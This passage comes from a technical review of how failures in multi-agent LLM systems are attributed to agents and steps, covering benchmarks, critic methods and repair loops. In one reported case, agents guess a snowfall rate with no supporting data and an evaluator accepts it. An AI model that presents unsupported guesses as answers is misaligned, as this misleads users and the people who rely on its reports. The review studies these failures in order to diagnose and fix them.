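2. The researcher opens the annual report and copies €4.1 million, the figure for 2024. The correct figure is €4.8 million.
3. The writer drafts an email with €4.1 million in it.
4. The checker, whose job is to compare the draft with the report, approves it without opening the report.
5. A mail program sends every approved draft.

Under the first definition, the decisive step is step 2 and the researcher is responsible. A proper check at step 4 would also have saved the run, but step 2 came earlier. Under the second definition, the decisive step is step 4 and the checker is responsible, because the team could still have caught the mistake until then. A critic that names step 4 would therefore be wrong under the first definition and right under the second. A developer could use either answer, since the researcher was careless at step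 2 and the checker was careless at step 4.

Taken literally, the second definition would move many labels towards the end of the trace, because a capable agent can nearly always notice an earlier mistake. In the example, the writer could also have reopened the report. Chen and colleagues avoid this by asking whether a later agent was explicitly responsible for catching the error. If the team had no checker, the label would move back to step 2. A critic therefore has to know what each agent was supposed to do as well as what it did.

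The first definition is hard to apply because annotators never see the corrected run and have to imagine how the other agents would have behaved. Under either definition, an early mistake doesn't count if the agents later fix it themselves. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) expects this to happen more often as models improve.

### Who&When and its first results

Who&When contains 184 failed runs on general-assistant tasks, many of which involve searching the web and combining facts. CaptainAgent, which assembles a new team for each task, produced 126 of the runs, with an average of about 9 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs a fixed team, and average about 29 steps. Papers call the two groups "algorithm-generated" and "hand-crafted" after how the teams were designed, but the failures in both groups arose naturally. Human experts labelled the responsible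 agent and the decisive step over several rounds until they agreed.

The original study tried three ways of prompting a critic:

- **Whole trace:** the critic reads everything and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step:** the critic sees one more step at a time and stops at the first one it judges to be the mistake.
- **Binary search:** the critic says which half of the trace contains the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step is left.

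Binary search needs only four answers for a 16-step trace, but a wrong first answer rules out the true step for good.

According to figures Chen and colleagues quote from the original study, GPT-4o identified the responsible agent in 51–54% of cases and the exact step in 12.5–13.5% when it read the whole trace. (Each trace has one labelled step and the critic names one, so exact-step accuracy equals both precision and recall for localisation.) In *StepFinder*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) later repeated all three methods with GPT-4o. Without the correct answer to the task, it found the step in 12–16% of the CaptainAgent traces, compared with 15% for choosing a step at random. On the Magentic-One traces, it scored 3–7%, compared with 5% for random choice. Giving GPT-4o the correct answer raised its best CaptainAgent score to 20% but left its best Magentic-One score at about 7%.

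### The best results of 2026

In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report the best result on the full set of 184 traces. Their method, also called DeFA, identified the responsible agent in 72.3% of cases and the exact step in 52.7%, using GLM-5.2. They also reran the three original methods on GLM-5.2 and two other 2026 models. Exact-step accuracy was 15–18% when the models read the whole trace at once, 22–27% when they went step by step, and 32–38% when they used binary search. Better models have therefore improved accuracy, but it also depends heavily on how they read the trace.

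Other papers report the two groups of traces separately. The table gives exact-step accuracy in percent. CHIEF is Wang and colleagues' method. FAMAS is an earlier method that reruns the failed task many times and compares the runs statistically. The last two rows come from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026), in which Zheng, Wu and colleagues prompted the models directly.

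| | CaptainAgent traces | Magentic-One traces |
|---|---|---|
| Random step | 15.1 | 4.6 |
| GPT-4o, whole trace | 11.9 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 14.0 | 7.5 |
| GPT-4o, binary search | 15.6 | 6.3 |
| StepFinder | 29.6 | 23.0 |
| FAMAS, with the correct answer | 23.8 | 41.4 |
| CHIEF | 45.6 | 29.3 |
| CHIEF, with the correct answer | 52.0 | 29.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0 | 39.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4 | 35.7 |

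The percentages in the last two rows are consistent with test sets of only 63 and 28 traces, about half of each group. A single Magentic-One trace would change a score by 3.6 points, so the order of the top few methods on Magentic-One traces is uncertain.

*FALAT* (2026), which searches through dependencies between steps, reached 46.0% and 29.1%. Its strongest model without the search, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 38.8% and 18.9%. The paper concluded that larger models alone do not reliably solve the problem. Zheng and colleagues agree, and among their small open models the larger ones were no better. But the conclusion looks too strong given their own results for GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8, which matched or beat most of the specialised methods with a direct prompt.

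### Tracing an error back through a graph

A trace lists steps in chronological order, but an error spreads through the steps that use the faulty result. CHIEF therefore turns the trace into a graph before it looks for the error. A language model divides the run into subtasks and summarises what each agent observed, thought, did and obtained. It then links steps to the earlier results they used.

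For each subtask, the model also writes down the goal, the preconditions, the relevant evidence and the criteria for success. Wang and colleagues call this description a "virtual oracle", although the model can get it wrong. CHIEF works backwards from the last subtask, marking the subtasks that missed their goals. It then looks for suspect agents within those subtasks, and for suspect steps within those agents' work.

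The last stage separates causes from consequences. If a suspect step received good input and produced a bad result, CHIEF attributes the failure to that step. If the input was already bad, it traces the data back to where the error entered. When agents get stuck in a loop, it attributes the failure to the planner if the planner keeps repeating the same instruction despite errors, or to the agent carrying out the work if the planner keeps trying sensible alternatives. It also rules out any step whose error a later step corrected.

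Wang and colleagues tested the method with parts removed. On the CaptainAgent traces, with the correct answer supplied, reading the whole trace found 13.5% of the decisive steps, adding the graph raised this to 24.6%, adding backtracking raised it to 34.1%, and the full method reached 52.0%. On the longer Magentic-One traces, the graph alone raised step accuracy from 5.2% to 19.0% but lowered agent accuracy from 50.0% to 37.9%. The graph seems to have helped only partly until the method could search it.

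FAMAS still did better than CHIEF on the Magentic-One traces, but it used about 432,000 tokens per trace, compared with 55,000 for CHIEF. FAMAS also has to run the task again, which may be impossible if an agent has already sent an email or deleted a file.

DeFA uses a similar graph. In one run, a web-searching agent retrieved a table of films at step 12, an assistant compared two rankings at step 16, and the team reported five shared films at step 19. The correct count was six. The table contained the missing film, *Demon Slayer*, but the assistant had left it out of the comparison. DeFA correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error by following the links from step 12 to 16 to 19.

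DeFA first collects candidate steps and then chooses among them. With GLM-5.2, the labelled step was among the candidates in 83.2% of traces, but DeFA chose it in only 52.7%. So DeFA failed more often in choosing the step than in finding it. When Deng and colleagues kept the same candidates but hid the links showing how errors had spread, accuracy fell to 40.2%, which is good evidence that the links help DeFA tell a cause from its consequences.

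### Scoring steps without writing text

StepFinder takes a cheaper approach, in which no language model reasons about the failure. A small embedding model turns the text of each step, and the name of the agent that acted, into lists of numbers. One network reads these lists forwards and backwards, and a second compares every step with every other. Each step then receives a score:

final score of step t = ℓₜ + β × Δₜ + γ × bₜ

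Here ℓₜ is the network's estimate that step t is at fault, and Δₜ measures how abruptly the run changes around that step. The last term, bₜ = −(t − 1)/(T − 1), penalizes later steps in a trace of T steps, falling from 0 at the first step to −1 at the last. The weights β and γ set how much Δₜ and bₜ count. StepFinder blames the step with the highest final score.

Zhu and colleagues trained StepFinder on 4,168 failed runs, most of which a language model had generated, including the errors. They tuned the weights separately for the two groups of traces, so a developer with a different set of agents might have to tune them again. Without the lateness penalty, accuracy fell by almost three points in both groups. Part of StepFinder's accuracy therefore comes from favoring early steps, where decisive errors tend to occur.

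StepFinder needed 0.61 seconds for a CaptainAgent trace, compared with 2.92 seconds for the fastest GPT-4o method. Its two accuracy scores in the table average about 27% over all 184 traces, and each of the three 2026 models that Deng and colleagues tested was more accurate with binary search. But StepFinder can also rank steps for a person to inspect. The labelled step was among its top three in 60% of the CaptainAgent traces and 30% of the Magentic-One traces.

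*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores each step without training a new network. The method compares the probability of the agent's action under a model trained with reinforcement learning and under an earlier version of that model. An action that training has made less probable gets a low score, and the lowest-scoring step is identified as the cause of the failure. On the Magentic-One traces, this method performed close to *AgenTracer*, an eight-billion-parameter model trained specifically for failure attribution.

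### What a model's activations contain

Zheng and colleagues asked whether small models fail at this task because they lack the necessary information or because they don't use it. They recorded the activations of seven open models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, at the end of each step in a trace. Then they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that adds up weighted activations, to recognise the decisive step.

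The probes identified the failing step much more accurately than the models' written answers did. On the CaptainAgent traces, exact-step accuracy was 11–24% with each model's best prompt and 37–48% with the probes. On the Magentic-One traces, it was 4–18% with the prompts and 18–29% with the probes. Zheng and colleagues describe this as a gap between the information inside the models and their written answers.

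They also tried to close the gap with a method called grafting. Some attention heads (the parts of a model that select which earlier text to use) tended to focus on the decisive step. Others had the most influence on the step number the model wrote. Grafting takes a vote among the first kind and pushes the second kind towards the winning step. It beat the best prompt for all seven models in both groups. Its best results were 38% on the CaptainAgent traces and 29% on the Magentic-One traces.

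The comparison between probes and prompts is uneven, however, because the probes were trained on labelled Who&When traces and the prompted models had no labels. A probe could raise its score just by learning that the label often falls on an early step or on a certain kind of agent, without any understanding of the failure. Grafting has a smaller version of this advantage, because Zheng and colleagues used labelled traces to choose some of the attention heads. So the study shows that the activations contain useful information, but not that the models had identified the cause and failed to report it. Developers with access to a stronger model may have less need for either method, since GPT-5.6 Terra's written answers beat every probe in both groups.

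### Giving the critic a fuller record

The Who&When traces record what each agent produced but not everything it received. If an agent doesn't meet a requirement, the critic can't tell whether the agent overlooked it or never received it. Chen and colleagues estimate that the missing inputs prevent reliable attribution in at least 21% of the traces.

TraceElephant adds the missing information. Each record includes the instructions and messages an agent saw at every step, its tool results, and the system's description and code. The 220 failed runs come from CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and SWE-Agent, which is a single agent that repairs software. The critic in the main tests was GPT-4o, which could look through the record and open individual steps, and also had the correct answer or test result.

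| What the critic could see | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the system | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs to the steps | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The paper describes the rise in step accuracy from 17% to 30% as a 76% improvement, which is the relative gain. The inputs mattered most. The description of the system may have helped partly because TraceElephant's definition of the decisive step requires the critic to know which agent was responsible for checking the others.

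Chen and colleagues also tested the critic's guesses by replaying the run. The critic named up to three suspect steps, and the system changed the instructions at a suspect step and checked whether the next three steps improved. This raised exact-step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, a gain of about seven traces out of 220. Replay helped modestly here, though GPT-4o is an old model and might have chosen poor suspects to test.

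The three ways of reading also ranked differently on TraceElephant. Reading the whole trace found 28% of the decisive steps, going step by step found 17%, and binary search found 13%. This is the reverse of what Deng and colleagues found on Who&When. Chen and colleagues suggest this may be because their traces are longer. Their CaptainAgent runs average 20.5 model calls, compared with 9.6 in Who&When, so the later step-by-step prompts may have become too long for GPT-4o to use well.

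### Long traces, near misses and disputed labels

Errors in long traces remain difficult to locate. DeFA's accuracy on Who&When was 45.8% for traces of 11 to 32 steps and 17.2% for those of 33 to 130. Early errors were also harder to find in TraceElephant's Magentic-One runs, where the critic found 52% of the decisive errors in the last third of the trace but only 8% of those in the first third. Most decisive errors in those runs came early, when the orchestrator was planning, and a bad plan may cause no visible trouble until much later.

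Exact-step accuracy counts a guess one step away as just as wrong as a guess fifty steps away, so many papers also report near misses. Including near misses can change which method ranks first. With GLM-5.2, DeFA led the whole-trace prompt by 35 points on exact steps, by 10 points within one step, and by 3 points within three steps. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the whole-trace prompt led DeFA within three steps, at 72.8% to 69.0%. Much of DeFA's advantage therefore comes from identifying the exact step rather than a nearby one. Some of the whole-trace prompt's near misses may come from miscounting the steps.

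A margin of three steps is very generous for a short trace. If every step is equally likely to be decisive, a random guess falls within three steps of the right one about 63% of the time in a nine-step trace and about 23% of the time in a 29-step trace. Guesses that are too early or too late also count the same under this margin, although only a late guess leaves the error in place.

The labels are open to dispute. Wang and colleagues describe a run in which the user wanted a place within a five-minute walk. The orchestrator handled that requirement poorly at step 14, the web-searching agent ignored it at step 16, and the failure became visible at step 19. A reasonable person could blame either agent. When TraceElephant's three annotators worked independently, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, compared with at least 0.979 for the simple puzzles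 in BIG-Bench Mistake. The annotators then settled the disputed cases by discussion, but a mismatch with one of those labels is only weak evidence that a critic's answer is wrong.

Researchers can avoid such disputes by causing the failure themselves. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying the beginning of a successful run and then inserting an error at a known step. Scores on it are far higher, with the whole-trace prompt reaching 68–72% and DeFA up to 80% on 300 of its text traces. Inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, and they can leave signs of the insertion. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one of the eight text systems, the agent's recorded reasoning stops at the inserted error. A critic could find the step by noticing where the reasoning stops, without understanding what went wrong.

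### Only failed runs

Every run in Who&When, Who&When Pro and TraceElephant ended in failure, and the critic's task is to explain that failure. This suits a developer investigating a complaint. A correction loop also has to examine successful runs, and a critic that must always name a step will name one even when the run has no errors. These benchmarks don't measure how often such a loop would trigger unnecessary repairs.

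Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that 900 of 1,000 runs succeed and a separate detector catches 80 of the 100 failures. A critic with DeFA's accuracy would find the decisive step in about 42 of those 80. The detector alone determines how many of the 900 successful runs the system would needlessly repair, and none of these scores measures the detector.

Sometimes a run fails for reasons other than the agent's behaviour. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) examined 100 failed runs of tool-using agents and removed 12 for this reason. In those 12 runs, a critic that had to choose a step would have blamed a correct one.

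Measuring such false accusations would require little new data. Chen and colleagues collected 380 runs for TraceElephant and discarded the 160 that succeeded. Giving those 160 runs to the same critics, with "no decisive step" as a permitted answer, would provide a first estimate of how often they blame a step in a successful run.

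## From a diagnosis to the right repair

Failure attribution ends once the critic has named a step. A correction loop must then act on that answer, and the same step can require very different actions. In the earlier example, a researcher agent copied the company's revenue for the wrong year at step 2, and the team emailed the figure to a client. Suppose a critic correctly names step 2.

| Action | When it suits this failure | How it can still go wrong |
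|---|---|---|
| Retry the whole run | The agent misread the report by chance | The agent misreads the same column again |
| Roll back to step 1 | Nothing after step 1 has had outside effects | The mail program has already sent the email |
| Edit the step | The system knows the right figure | The draft written from the old figure stays as it was |
| Fetch information | The report doesn't contain the 2025 figure | The search returns an analyst's estimate |
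| Ask the user | "Revenue" could mean two different figures | The report already answers the question |
| Stop | The company hasn't published the figure yet | Rereading one page would have solved the problem |

The correct recovery-action rate would measure this choice, but hardly any study reports it. Most papers report only whether the diagnosis matched a label and whether the next run succeeded. If the next run fails, the diagnosis may have been wrong, the action may have been unsuitable, or the agent may have carried out a suitable action badly.

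### PROBE and its diagnosis-recovery gap

PROBE, a system from Nankai University and Microsoft, shows how far apart diagnosis and recovery can be. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Debugging the Debuggers*, built it for agents that repair software, carry out office workflows and fix cloud services. It works in three stages after a failed run:

1. It collects the run's model calls, tool calls, error messages and test verdicts, and looks for signs of trouble such as repeated errors or a long stretch without progress.
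2. A language model writes a diagnosis in a fixed form. It names a concrete sign of the failure in the record, the main cause, and what the agent did wrong once the sign had appeared.
3. A rule-based "guidance gate" turns the diagnosis into an instruction, but only if the record supports it and the agent could act on it.

The instruction has to specify what to revisit, what to do there, how to check the result and when to hold back. In one case, registration requests couldn't reach a cloud service because its configuration gave the wrong port number, and the agent had submitted its work without testing the connection. PROBE instructed the agent to compare the two port numbers, correct any mismatch, repeat the registration request, and submit only once it worked. When the cause is outside the agent's control, such as a platform outage, the gate suggests only cautious steps like collecting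 more evidence.

Zhao and colleagues tested PROBE on 257 tasks that an agent had failed on its first attempt. The agent got one more attempt at each task, with the same tools and budget, and only the feedback differed. One baseline gave the agent only the evaluator's verdict. Two others added a summary of the trace recorded by AgentOps or LangSmith, which are tools for monitoring agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote both the summaries and PROBE's diagnoses.

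| Feedback | Cause identified | Tasks recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | not measured | 6 (2.3%) |
| AgentOps summary | 38 (14.8%) | 24 (9.3%) |
| LangSmith summary | 56 (21.8%) | 24 (9.3%) |
| PROBE | 168 (65.4%) | 56 (21.8%) |

The 65.4% is top-1 diagnosis accuracy, the share of cases in which the diagnosis's main cause matches the category that two software engineers had chosen from a list of six. A diagnosis doesn't have to name a step to count as correct. The largest category, insufficient validation, covers 83 of the 257 cases, so a critic that always gave this answer would score 32% and beat both summaries. PROBE's diagnosis matched the engineers' category in 81 of those 83 cases but in only half of the other 174.

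### What the two percentages can't tell

Zhao and colleagues call the difference between 65.4% and 21.8% a diagnosis-recovery gap, and conclude that an accurate diagnosis is necessary for recovery but not sufficient. Fewer than a third of the 168 correctly diagnosed tasks recovered. In total 56 tasks recovered, but the paper's figures for each category show that some of these did not have a correct diagnosis. The paper doesn't report how many did.

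| Cause chosen by the engineers | Cases | Cause identified | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient validation | 83 | 81 | 21 |
| Mishandled tool failure | 47 | 20 | 3 |
| Wrong state or workflow | 42 | 35 | 6 |
| Faulty patch or submission | 35 | 12 | 15 |
| Repeated attempts without progress | 26 | 6 | 5 |
| Mishandled runtime environment | 24 | 14 | 6 |

In the patch and submission category, PROBE identified the cause in 12 cases and the agent recovered in 15, so at least three recoveries followed a wrong diagnosis. The same reasoning sets limits for every category. If D is the number of correct diagnoses, R the number of recoveries and N the number of cases, then

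max(0, D + R − N) ≤ recoveries after a correct diagnosis ≤ min(D, R)

Across the six categories, between 19 and 53 correctly diagnosed tasks recovered, a rate of 11% to 32%. After a wrong diagnosis, the recovery rate was between 3% and 42%. A correct diagnosis probably helped, but these counts can't show it because the ranges overlap. A correct diagnosis was not sufficient, since at least 115 correctly diagnosed tasks failed again, nor was it strictly necessary, since some tasks recovered after a wrong one.

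The feedback itself may explain some recoveries after a wrong diagnosis. Even when the gate rejects a diagnosis, PROBE may remind the agent to rerun its checks or not to submit too early. That reminder could be enough for an agent that had submitted an unfinished patch. Tool failures are harder to recover from because the agent often needs a different strategy, not just a local correction.

One comparison suggests that the instruction matters separately from the diagnosis. On the cloud tasks, PROBE and the LangSmith summary each identified the cause in 22 of 49 cases, but the agent recovered in 15 cases with PROBE's feedback and 8 with the summary. The numbers are small, and the two methods may have correctly diagnosed different cases.

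### Reruns as a control

An agent that fails a task can succeed on the next attempt without any help. If it solves a task half the time, a second attempt after a failure will also succeed half the time, and when it does, any diagnosis given in between will seem to have worked. Researchers therefore need to know how often a plain rerun succeeds. Studies of code repair use blind resampling for the same purpose.

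In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how unstable runs by teams of agents are. They repeated 54 successful runs on web tasks three times each with the same settings. Of the 162 repeats, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 tasks failed at least once, even though the model ran at temperature 0, which should make its output nearly repeatable.

They then tried to repair 536 failed runs. Their software, SymTrace, records every response from a model or tool. To test a repair, it restarts the system and feeds it the recorded responses up to a chosen step, then lets the agents continue live. The steps before the repair stay the same, so a chance difference in those steps can't explain a success.

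In its main method, SymTrace uses rules and a language-model judge to detect four symptoms: a broken constraint, repetition without progress, an unresolved runtime problem, or a mismatch between plan, action and outcome. It then returns to the suspicious step and gives the agent an instruction that fits the symptom. For repetition, for example, it tells the agent to take an action that makes progress.

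| Method | Attempts | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun without guidance | up to 3 | 37 (6.90%) |
| Rerun after self-reflection | up to 3 | 23 (4.29%) |
| Rerun after a critic's comments | up to 3 | 20 (3.73%) |
| Return to a random step | 1 | 20 (3.73%) |
| Return to the last step | 1 | 7 (1.31%) |
| Return to the suspicious step, with an instruction | 1 | 108 (20.15%) |

One guided intervention repaired almost three times as many failures as three plain reruns. General comments from self-reflection or a critic did no better than no comments. Without the plain reruns for comparison, a paper could have credited the critic's comments with 20 repairs.

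The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the location from the effect of the instruction, as Luan and colleagues acknowledge. The agents received an instruction only at the step the judge found suspicious, so nobody knows how well the same instruction would have worked at a random step. In 71% of the runs, only two or three recorded events came before the point where human annotators had placed the failure. If the judge's suspicious steps also came this early, most interventions redid nearly the whole run, and the instruction probably helped more than keeping the beginning did.

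A rerun can produce an accepted answer without repairing anything. One task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023, but the pages the agents retrieved didn't contain the data. After self-reflection or a critic's comments, the agents reported that they couldn't determine the rate. In the plain rerun, the agents guessed 30% from general weather patterns, and the evaluator accepted it. Stopping was the better action given the evidence they had, but the guess scored higher.

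A message can also help an agent just by interrupting it. To control for this, *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of agents on long security tasks, compares a message containing the information an agent seems to lack with a placebo message inserted at the same point. It measures whether the agent reaches the specific checkpoint that the information should help with.

### Repairs after a diagnosis, compared with other reruns

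AgentDebugX is an open-source toolkit that follows a similar cycle of detecting a failure, attributing it, proposing a fix and rerunning the task. Zhu, Ye and colleagues tested it on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants (*AgentDebugX*, 2026). The toolkit repaired 13 of 73 failed tasks in one rerun, while three other self-correction methods each repaired between 4 and 6.

According to *AgentDebugX and the Closed-Loop Debugging Gap* (2026), a practitioner's account of the toolkit, the diagnosis starts with two separate searches for the decisive step. One reads the whole trace. The other works backwards through the handovers between agents or, with a single agent, repeatedly halves the trace. If the searches pick different steps, the model compares the two side by side. It then writes one concrete fix, which goes into the rerun. The other methods were Reflexion, CRITIC and AutoManual.

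Those methods also had a rerun, so luck alone is unlikely to explain all 13 repairs, but the lead is only seven to nine tasks. Overall accuracy rose from 55.8% to 63.6%, which exactly matches 13 extra successes among 165 tasks. The calculation therefore leaves the 92 successful runs unchanged, which a deployed system could do only if it knew which runs had failed. With the same small model, the toolkit named the right agent and step in 28.8% of Who&When traces, but that accuracy was measured on different runs and can't explain the GAIA repairs.

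*Doctor-RAG* (Jiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) repairs agents that answer questions by searching documents. It sorts their failures into four types, each with its own repair. If the answer is right but in the wrong format, the system rewrites only the answer. If the evidence is sufficient but the reasoning is wrong, it reasons again from the first faulty step. If a good query found too little, it rewords the query and retrieves more documents. If the query itself was misguided, it makes a new plan.

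With Qwen3-8B and a standard search agent, repairs based on a diagnosis fixed 21.8% of failures, compared with 12.2% for a plain rerun. With the Search-R1 agent, the figures were 19.8% and 16.6%. Jiao and colleagues tested every method on the same failed runs, so with Search-R1 a plain rerun fixed about 84% as many failures as the diagnosed repairs did.

### What specific feedback adds

A few words of feedback may be enough for an agent to choose a better action. Suppose a user asks for a flight to Sydney without giving a date, and the agent makes one up. A message that the system blocked a "hallucination" may lead the agent to change the destination or try another date. If the message identifies the made-up date as the problem, the agent has better reason to ask the user for one.

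*Actionable Hallucination Detection* tested this with a "latent critic", a small add-on that reads the internal activations of the agent's own model while it writes a tool call. Naming the faulty parameter raised recovery to 37.0% on familiar kinds of task, as mentioned earlier, and from 20.0% to 29.3% on tools with unfamiliar schemas (the definitions of what information a tool takes). The second gain is less certain because both figures have reported margins of about five points.

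Specific feedback also reduced the share of correct calls that the critic wrongly blocked, from 9.4% with the general message to 2.9% when the message named the parameter. Both versions used the same detector, so the difference presumably comes from what the agents did after a block. With the general message, they often kept guessing, which gave the detector more calls to judge. On unfamiliar tools, the rate of false blocks fell only from 15.9% to 13.2%.

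Most agents still failed to recover after the critic intervened. On unfamiliar tools, only about 2% of whole conversations succeeded under any method, so the better feedback improved individual tool calls but did not enable the agents to finish the task. The researchers suggest training agents specifically to recover.

Models can also fail to use good external feedback on easier work. *Feedback Friction* (2025) describes this problem, and its experiments ruled out the model's confidence, its familiarity with the data and the complexity of the reasoning as causes. Changing how the model sampled its answers helped only modestly. The cause remains unknown, and the paper proposes training models to use feedback and critics to give better guidance.

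Feedback can still be useful despite this resistance. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large and a small model rewrote flawed responses with or without a user's comment about the flaw. In the naturalistic data, the large model resolved 70% of the issues without the comment and 89% with it. The small model resolved 26% without it and 53% with it. The comment helped the small model more, but that model still left nearly half of the issues unresolved.

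Jin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, give a more detailed account of where feedback gets lost. For feedback to lead to recovery, the agent has to see the error, respond to it, fix it locally and then finish the whole task correctly. With the small model Qwen3.5-9B, the point of failure depended on the task:

- In difficult programming tasks, the system showed the model an error in 70–76% of runs, but the model repaired at most 2% of them. The test verdicts were too coarse to point to a fix.
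- In spreadsheet tasks, the model repaired about two thirds of the errors it responded to, but only about a fifth of those runs ended with a correct workbook. Together, that is about 13%.

Feedback corrected failures much more often when they had left a visible error signal. On SQuAD, where the answer is a short phrase from a given text, it corrected 76.9% of failures with an error signal and 1.3% of those without one. Almost all of these corrections fixed the answer's format, so the higher rate is weak evidence that feedback can fix wrong answers.

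### Matching the repair to the failure

If different failures need different repairs, a mismatched repair should do worse than a matched one. *Diagnosis Before Recovery* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a system called DARC on three benchmarks, each with one dominant kind of failure. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, agents attempt actions that the situation doesn't allow, so DARC ranks the allowed actions and shows the agent only the top 12. In AppWorld, agents lack the procedures for using several apps together, so DARC supplies them. In a financial data task, agents break strict format rules, so DARC supplies worked examples. The table gives success or accuracy in percent.

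| | Matched repair | General playbook | Mismatched repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 91.9 | 52.2 | 52.2 |
| AppWorld | 70.2 | 61.9 | 64.9 |
| Financial data | 94.5 | 80.5 | 37.8 |

On the financial data, the model scored 38.0% with no repair, so the mismatched repair did not help. The differences on AppWorld are small enough that they could be due to chance.

A further test separates the effect of the diagnosis from that of the repair. On 134 ALFWorld tasks, the agent solved 53 unaided, 52 when told the diagnosis, and 121 when also given the ranked list of actions. The agent kept attempting impossible actions, and knowing this evidently didn't tell it which actions were possible. The list needed matching instructions to be useful. Without them it added less than four points, and the instructions alone added nothing.

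DARC makes one diagnosis per benchmark, before the test, and applies the same policy to every task, so it doesn't show that a system can choose the right repair for an individual failure. The ALFWorld ranking also relies on rules designed for that kind of task, which may account for much of the gain. On AppWorld, DARC tries another repair only after the benchmark's verifier reports that the previous one failed, and a deployed agent would rarely have such a reliable signal.

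Jin and colleagues came closer to scoring the choice of repair. They labelled each failure and assigned it a remedy before looking at any outcomes, then tested that remedy and the alternatives on the same failures. They assigned written instructions to missing procedures, a system that reports errors and allows retries to execution errors, and a stronger model to missing knowledge or poor reasoning.

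The assigned remedy beat the average alternative by 9.6 points for execution errors and by 64.5 points for missing ability. For missing procedures, the advantage was only 3.8 points and could easily be due to chance. Switching to a stronger model rescued the most failures of every type, but this is closer to replacing the agent than repairing it. Among remedies that kept the same model, error reports and retries rescued 33.5% of execution failures, compared with 18.4% for the next best remedy.

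In 59.7% of the comparisons, none of the tested remedies worked, so no choice among them could have succeeded. A score for the choice of action has to allow for these cases, and for failures that more than one remedy can repair. *DoVer* (2025), which tests suspected causes by changing a run and replaying it, found that different interventions could each repair the same failure.

A system could also learn the effect of each repair directly. During training, *DAAF* (2026) replays failed tasks with one part of the system replaced and learns whether each replacement helps or harms. Given a new failure, it predicts which change would improve the outcome, or recommends no change if the evidence is too weak. It doesn't need to identify which step caused the failure, but it can only recommend changes that developers have already prepared.

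### When to ask and when to stop

A critic's confidence can also help choose the action. In *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026) developed Loci for assistants that misunderstand something early in a conversation. In their example, a user asks for a flight "not before 6 p.m." and the assistant records that the flight must leave before 6 p.m. The user later rejects the flight it proposes. The assistant can tell from the rejection that something went wrong, but not which recorded requirement is wrong.

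Loci considers every option the user might have wanted and asks which records would have to be wrong if that option were the right one. The probability that record i is wrong is

cᵢ = Σ b(x) × [1 − ℓᵢ(x)]

where b(x) is the probability that the user wants option x, and ℓᵢ(x) is 1 if record i allows that option and 0 if it rules it out. Suppose, with invented figures, that three flights remain possible:

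| Flight | Probability | Allowed by "before 6 p.m." | Allowed by "under €200" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evening, €150 | 0.6 | no | yes |
| Evening, €300 | 0.1 | no | no |
| Morning, €300 | 0.3 | yes | no |

The time record is wrong with probability 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, and the price record with probability 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. The two add up to more than 1 because both records could be wrong at once.

Loci then compares the highest probability with two thresholds. It leaves the record alone if the probability is below the lower threshold, deletes the record without asking if it is above the upper one, and checks with the user if it is in between. With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.9, it would ask about the departure time. A question takes one turn, while deleting a correct record may take several, because the assistant has to collect the information again.

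In simulated conversations with the highest rate of planted errors, Loci correctly ranked a wrong record first in 74.4% of failures, compared with 62.8% for the best alternative. In freer conversations, where the assistant's mistakes arose naturally, Loci needed 46–79% fewer extra turns than the strongest baseline to reach the right answer. The method depends on a known list of options and a user who notices the failure, and it assumes that the user always answers checking questions reliably.

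Sometimes the best choice is to give up. *Calibration Is Not Control* (2026) includes a rare test that compares the available actions in hindsight. In ALFWorld, two models each had eight chances to reflect and retry. One succeeded once and the other twice, but this never beat letting the agent continue. Quitting was the best action in six of the eight cases, and repair was never the best for either model. A loop that always attempts a repair would therefore have chosen the wrong action every time, even with a perfect diagnosis. The sample is tiny, though, and the result depends on how the researchers weighed wasted effort against a possible success.

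## Locating bugs from failing tests

A failing test proves that a program gives a wrong result, so detecting the error doesn't require a language model. The fault could still be in any line that helped to produce that result. Software engineers have long narrowed the search by recording which lines each test runs. In spectrum-based fault localisation, the lines considered most likely to be faulty are those that failing tests run and passing tests mostly don't.

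A common way to rank the suspects is the Ochiai score. For line ℓ,

s(ℓ) = n_f(ℓ) / √(N_f × [n_f(ℓ) + n_p(ℓ)])

where N_f is the number of failing tests, and n_f(ℓ) and n_p(ℓ) are the numbers of failing and passing tests that run the line. The score is 1 if every failing test and no passing test runs the line, and 0 if no failing test runs it.

Suppose a delivery costs €5 plus €2 for each kilogram above 10, but the programmer typed 20 instead of 2. Three tests run the program with parcels of 4, 12 and 15 kg.

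| Line | 4 kg (passes) | 12 kg (fails) | 15 kg (fails) | Ochiai score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. `cost = 5` | runs | runs | runs | 2/√(2 × 3) = 0.82 |
| 2. `if weight > 10:` | runs | runs | runs | 0.82 |
| 3. `    extra = weight - 10` | – | runs | runs | 2/√(2 × 2) = 1 |
| 4. `    cost = cost + 20 * extra` | – | runs | runs | 1 |
| 5. `return cost` | runs | runs | runs | 0.82 |

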